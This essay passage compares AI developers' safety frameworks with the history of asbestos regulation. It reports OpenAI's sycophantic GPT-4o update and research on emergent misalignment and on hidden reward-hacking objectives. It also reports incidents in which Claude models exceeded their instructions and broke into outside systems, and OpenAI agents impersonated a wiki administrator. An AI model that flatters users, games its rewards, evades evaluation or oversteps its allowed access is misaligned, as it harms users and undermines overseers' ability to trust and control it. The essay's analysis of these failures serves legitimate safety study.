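The companies that build the most capable AI models organise much of their safety work around short lists of named dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. They test new models for these dangers and add safeguards when the results exceed a set level. The students who saw a shortened fault tree largely overlooked the causes it left out, and a company with a short list might neglect unlisted harms in the same way. There is some evidence that this happens, though in one of the best-documented cases, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, the company had already named and discussed the harm but had no test for it before release.

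### How developers choose what to test for

A safety framework is a company's published account of which AI capabilities could cause a catastrophe, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 edition, the company tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

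Requiring that a danger be measurable makes sense, because nobody can set a threshold for something they can't measure. But this requirement excludes any harm that has no test yet from OpenAI's main list, and mesothelioma would not have met it in 1950. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list of dangers that need more research.

Which risks a company lists also depends on judgement. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the April 2025 edition of its framework, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

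Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its framework in 2026 and now publishes regular risk reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), critic Nathan Calvin objects that the new version drops a commitment to slow down or stop, regardless of what competitors do, if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

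Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) analyses three threats: misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), models automating research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not among them, although Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities.

Unlike the British asbestos limit of 1968, the report explicitly addresses dangers that Anthropic may have missed. It argues that the company would very probably have noticed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. The report also defends the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", and lists ways its analysis could be wrong. For example, models may recognise that they are in a test more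 often than Anthropic believes.

The argument from earlier models depends on how well those models were monitored. If bad behaviour could have gone unnoticed, their apparent good behaviour is no more reassuring than the sight of healthy pensioners at an asbestos factory's party.

### Whether the tests would detect a higher risk

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had probably been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

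Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and a search would find such a flaw half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 5%. If the search would find the flaw 95% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. People who do not know how often their search would find a flaw cannot tell which figure applies.

The review was fairly brief. The three reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Because of examples that the public version left out, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

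In May, METR (2026) had found a different weakness in Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. The analysis resembles an asbestos limit based on a single disease, because Anthropic concentrated on one endpoint and neglected harm that could come sooner. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

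METR returned to the subject in November, after the August report, with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, but thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Companies can also fail to control a danger that is already on the list. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap affected protection against known types of chemical and biological weapons. A longer list would not have helped, just as knowing about mesothelioma would not have made inspectors enforce the existing dust rules.

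In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may only teach models to do well on the tests. In her view, no company's public safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about loss of control. Cotra works with METR, which does the kind of outside investigation she recommends, but she gives reasons readers can check.

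### The European duty to look further

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines a fixed list with a duty to search beyond it. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four "systemic risks" that developers of the most advanced models must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
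- loss of human control over AI;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also compile a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's suggested examples include harm to public mental health and the concentration of power. Signatories must consider what they know about similar models and past incidents, so when a harm appears in one product, they should look for it in others.

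The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed set of questions, to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". No asbestos rule of the 1930s or 1960s required employers to do anything like this.

However, companies do the open-ended testing to understand a systemic risk they have already identified, so it may not go far beyond the list. The wider duty is also hard to enforce, because when a company reports no additional risks, regulators cannot easily tell whether there were none or the company did not look hard enough.

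### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health or make them emotionally reliant on the model. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

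OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. For this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The update went through OpenAI's usual checks before release:

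| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
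| Test for sycophancy | – | Not part of the release process |

The scores were good but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI chose to release the update. Within two days the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI had been discussing it in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models' behavior had an entire section against sycophancy. The closest asbestos parallel is therefore the British limit of 1968, which omitted lung cancer even though it was a known danger.

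The case is good evidence that passing tests creates false confidence. Experts had noticed something wrong, but OpenAI trusted measurements that could not detect it. The evidence that other dangers drew attention away from sycophancy is weaker. OpenAI wrote that it reviewed general behaviour in a "less robust and formalized" way than the safety risks it was tracking, so those risks did get more careful treatment. That does not show that OpenAI would have tested for sycophancy if it had worried less about weapons. Some of the expert testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style, which was a more direct distraction.

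The company had also been slow to respond as people used ChatGPT more for deeply personal advice. It had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus of its safety work. British asbestos regulators similarly concentrated on factories as the use of asbestos spread to shipyards and building sites.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. The tests will help with the next flattering model, but being willing to act on testers' doubts is more useful against harms that nobody has named.

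### Public concern and a company's confidence

Critics of AI companies sometimes make the opposite complaint, that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms or the benefits of AI, or read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how serious they would be.

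The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The difference did not appear in the third and largest study. All groups remained more worried about AI's ability to cause present harms than its ability to cause catastrophes.

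The experiments are good evidence that the public can worry about two kinds of danger at once. They are weaker evidence about masking, because participants rated only dangers that Hoes and Gilardi had named and did not have to think of any that were missing. The dangers also received attention in a different order than in the asbestos case, where the first danger was established and the second unknown.

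An organisation's confidence depends on more than how worried its staff are. A survey participant can easily give two dangers high ratings, but a company with limited staff and a launch date must decide which tests can stop a release. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, but no test for it could stop the update.

### Ways to find unlisted risks

An experiment published in 2025 shows how a narrow test can miss a much broader problem. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and some of these answers included statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave harmful or hostile answers to the same questions.

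The researchers found the effect by accident, and it surprised other specialists. A test for unsafe code would have found the fault they had trained into the model, but not the broader misbehaviour. That misbehaviour did not appear when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security class. The effect supports the European Environment Agency's advice to treat one harmful property as a reason to suspect others.

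*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct test of open-ended searching. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI responses, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them its hidden aim. Three teams found the aim. The fourth failed; it could only put questions to the model, without access to its internal workings or training data. The successful teams had an advantage over real testers because they knew there was something to find. Even so, the experiment shows that people can discover a problem nobody has named for them, and that their chances depend on how much access they have.

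Hazard analysis is a more structured kind of search. Safety engineers use a method called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for aircraft and other complex systems. They begin with the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they ask what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too long or short. An analyst applying STPA to ChatGPT would treat the decision to release an update as a control action and ask how the company could release a harmful model even though every test was favourable. One answer is that users may give high ratings to behaviour that harms them.

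Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, who developed much of the method, report in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that it found more accident scenarios than older techniques in several comparisons. In some cases, a real accident had occurred that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA identified its cause. Leveson and Thomas have a stake in the method, however, and there is still little evidence from AI. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI system and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss, but this was an exercise on paper.

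Incident reporting finds harms that testing and analysis have missed, but only after they happen. Cybersecurity tests produced several examples in 2026. In one, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 for hacking ability, a listed danger, when the test itself caused harm. The model went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

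Claude models had also broken into outside systems during other tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. That search had missed a set of tests with internet access, and the company found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts to show METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no others as serious.

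The outside review led Anthropic to a case its own search had missed. But the larger scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it was mainly a search for more incidents of the same kind. A different sort of harm could have gone unnoticed in the same transcripts.

Explaining an incident by a familiar fault can also end an inquiry too early. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, according to Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The company later withdrew from that position. The configuration error was real, just as many mesothelioma patients did have tuberculosis, but it did not explain why the models acted as they did once they were online.

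Reports are useful only if companies share them. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at times impersonating its administrator. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. The EU Code requires companies to report serious incidents to regulators within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm. In testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents, Painter (2026) told senators that they needed reliable information about what people had observed AI systems doing.

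### How AI differs from asbestos

In 2019 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain told the health news site STAT that machine learning was like asbestos because it ends up everywhere without anyone deciding to install it, and its harms may emerge only when it is too hard to remove. The writer Cory Doctorow made a similar comparison of AI to asbestos in 2025. Both were concerned with how widely the technology spreads and how long it lasts, and neither argued that one known harm was hiding another.

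The delays in the AI cases were much shorter than the 40 years that mesothelioma typically takes to appear. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic found a January 2026 incident in August of that year. A company that claims a model is safe may therefore learn quickly that it was wrong. It can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did in about a day, whereas asbestos stays in a building until somebody removes it. However, a developer cannot withdraw a model that it has published for anyone to copy.

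People have also named many AI dangers before they caused any harm. In May 2023, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody issued a similar warning about mesothelioma in 1930. Much of the argument about AI therefore concerns how likely the named dangers are and whether the tests can detect them. The European Environment Agency's term for this is uncertainty, as distinct from ignorance.

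The asbestos history is most relevant to AI harms that build up slowly. If years of relying on a chatbot damaged people's relationships or their ability to make decisions, neither a test before release nor a few days of monitoring would show it. Because companies replace their models every few months, a developer could blame the harm researchers eventually measured on an older version, just as asbestos managers blamed cancers on the dust of earlier decades. To detect such effects, researchers would have to follow large groups of users for years and record many outcomes, as Doll did when he counted deaths from every cause at Rochdale.
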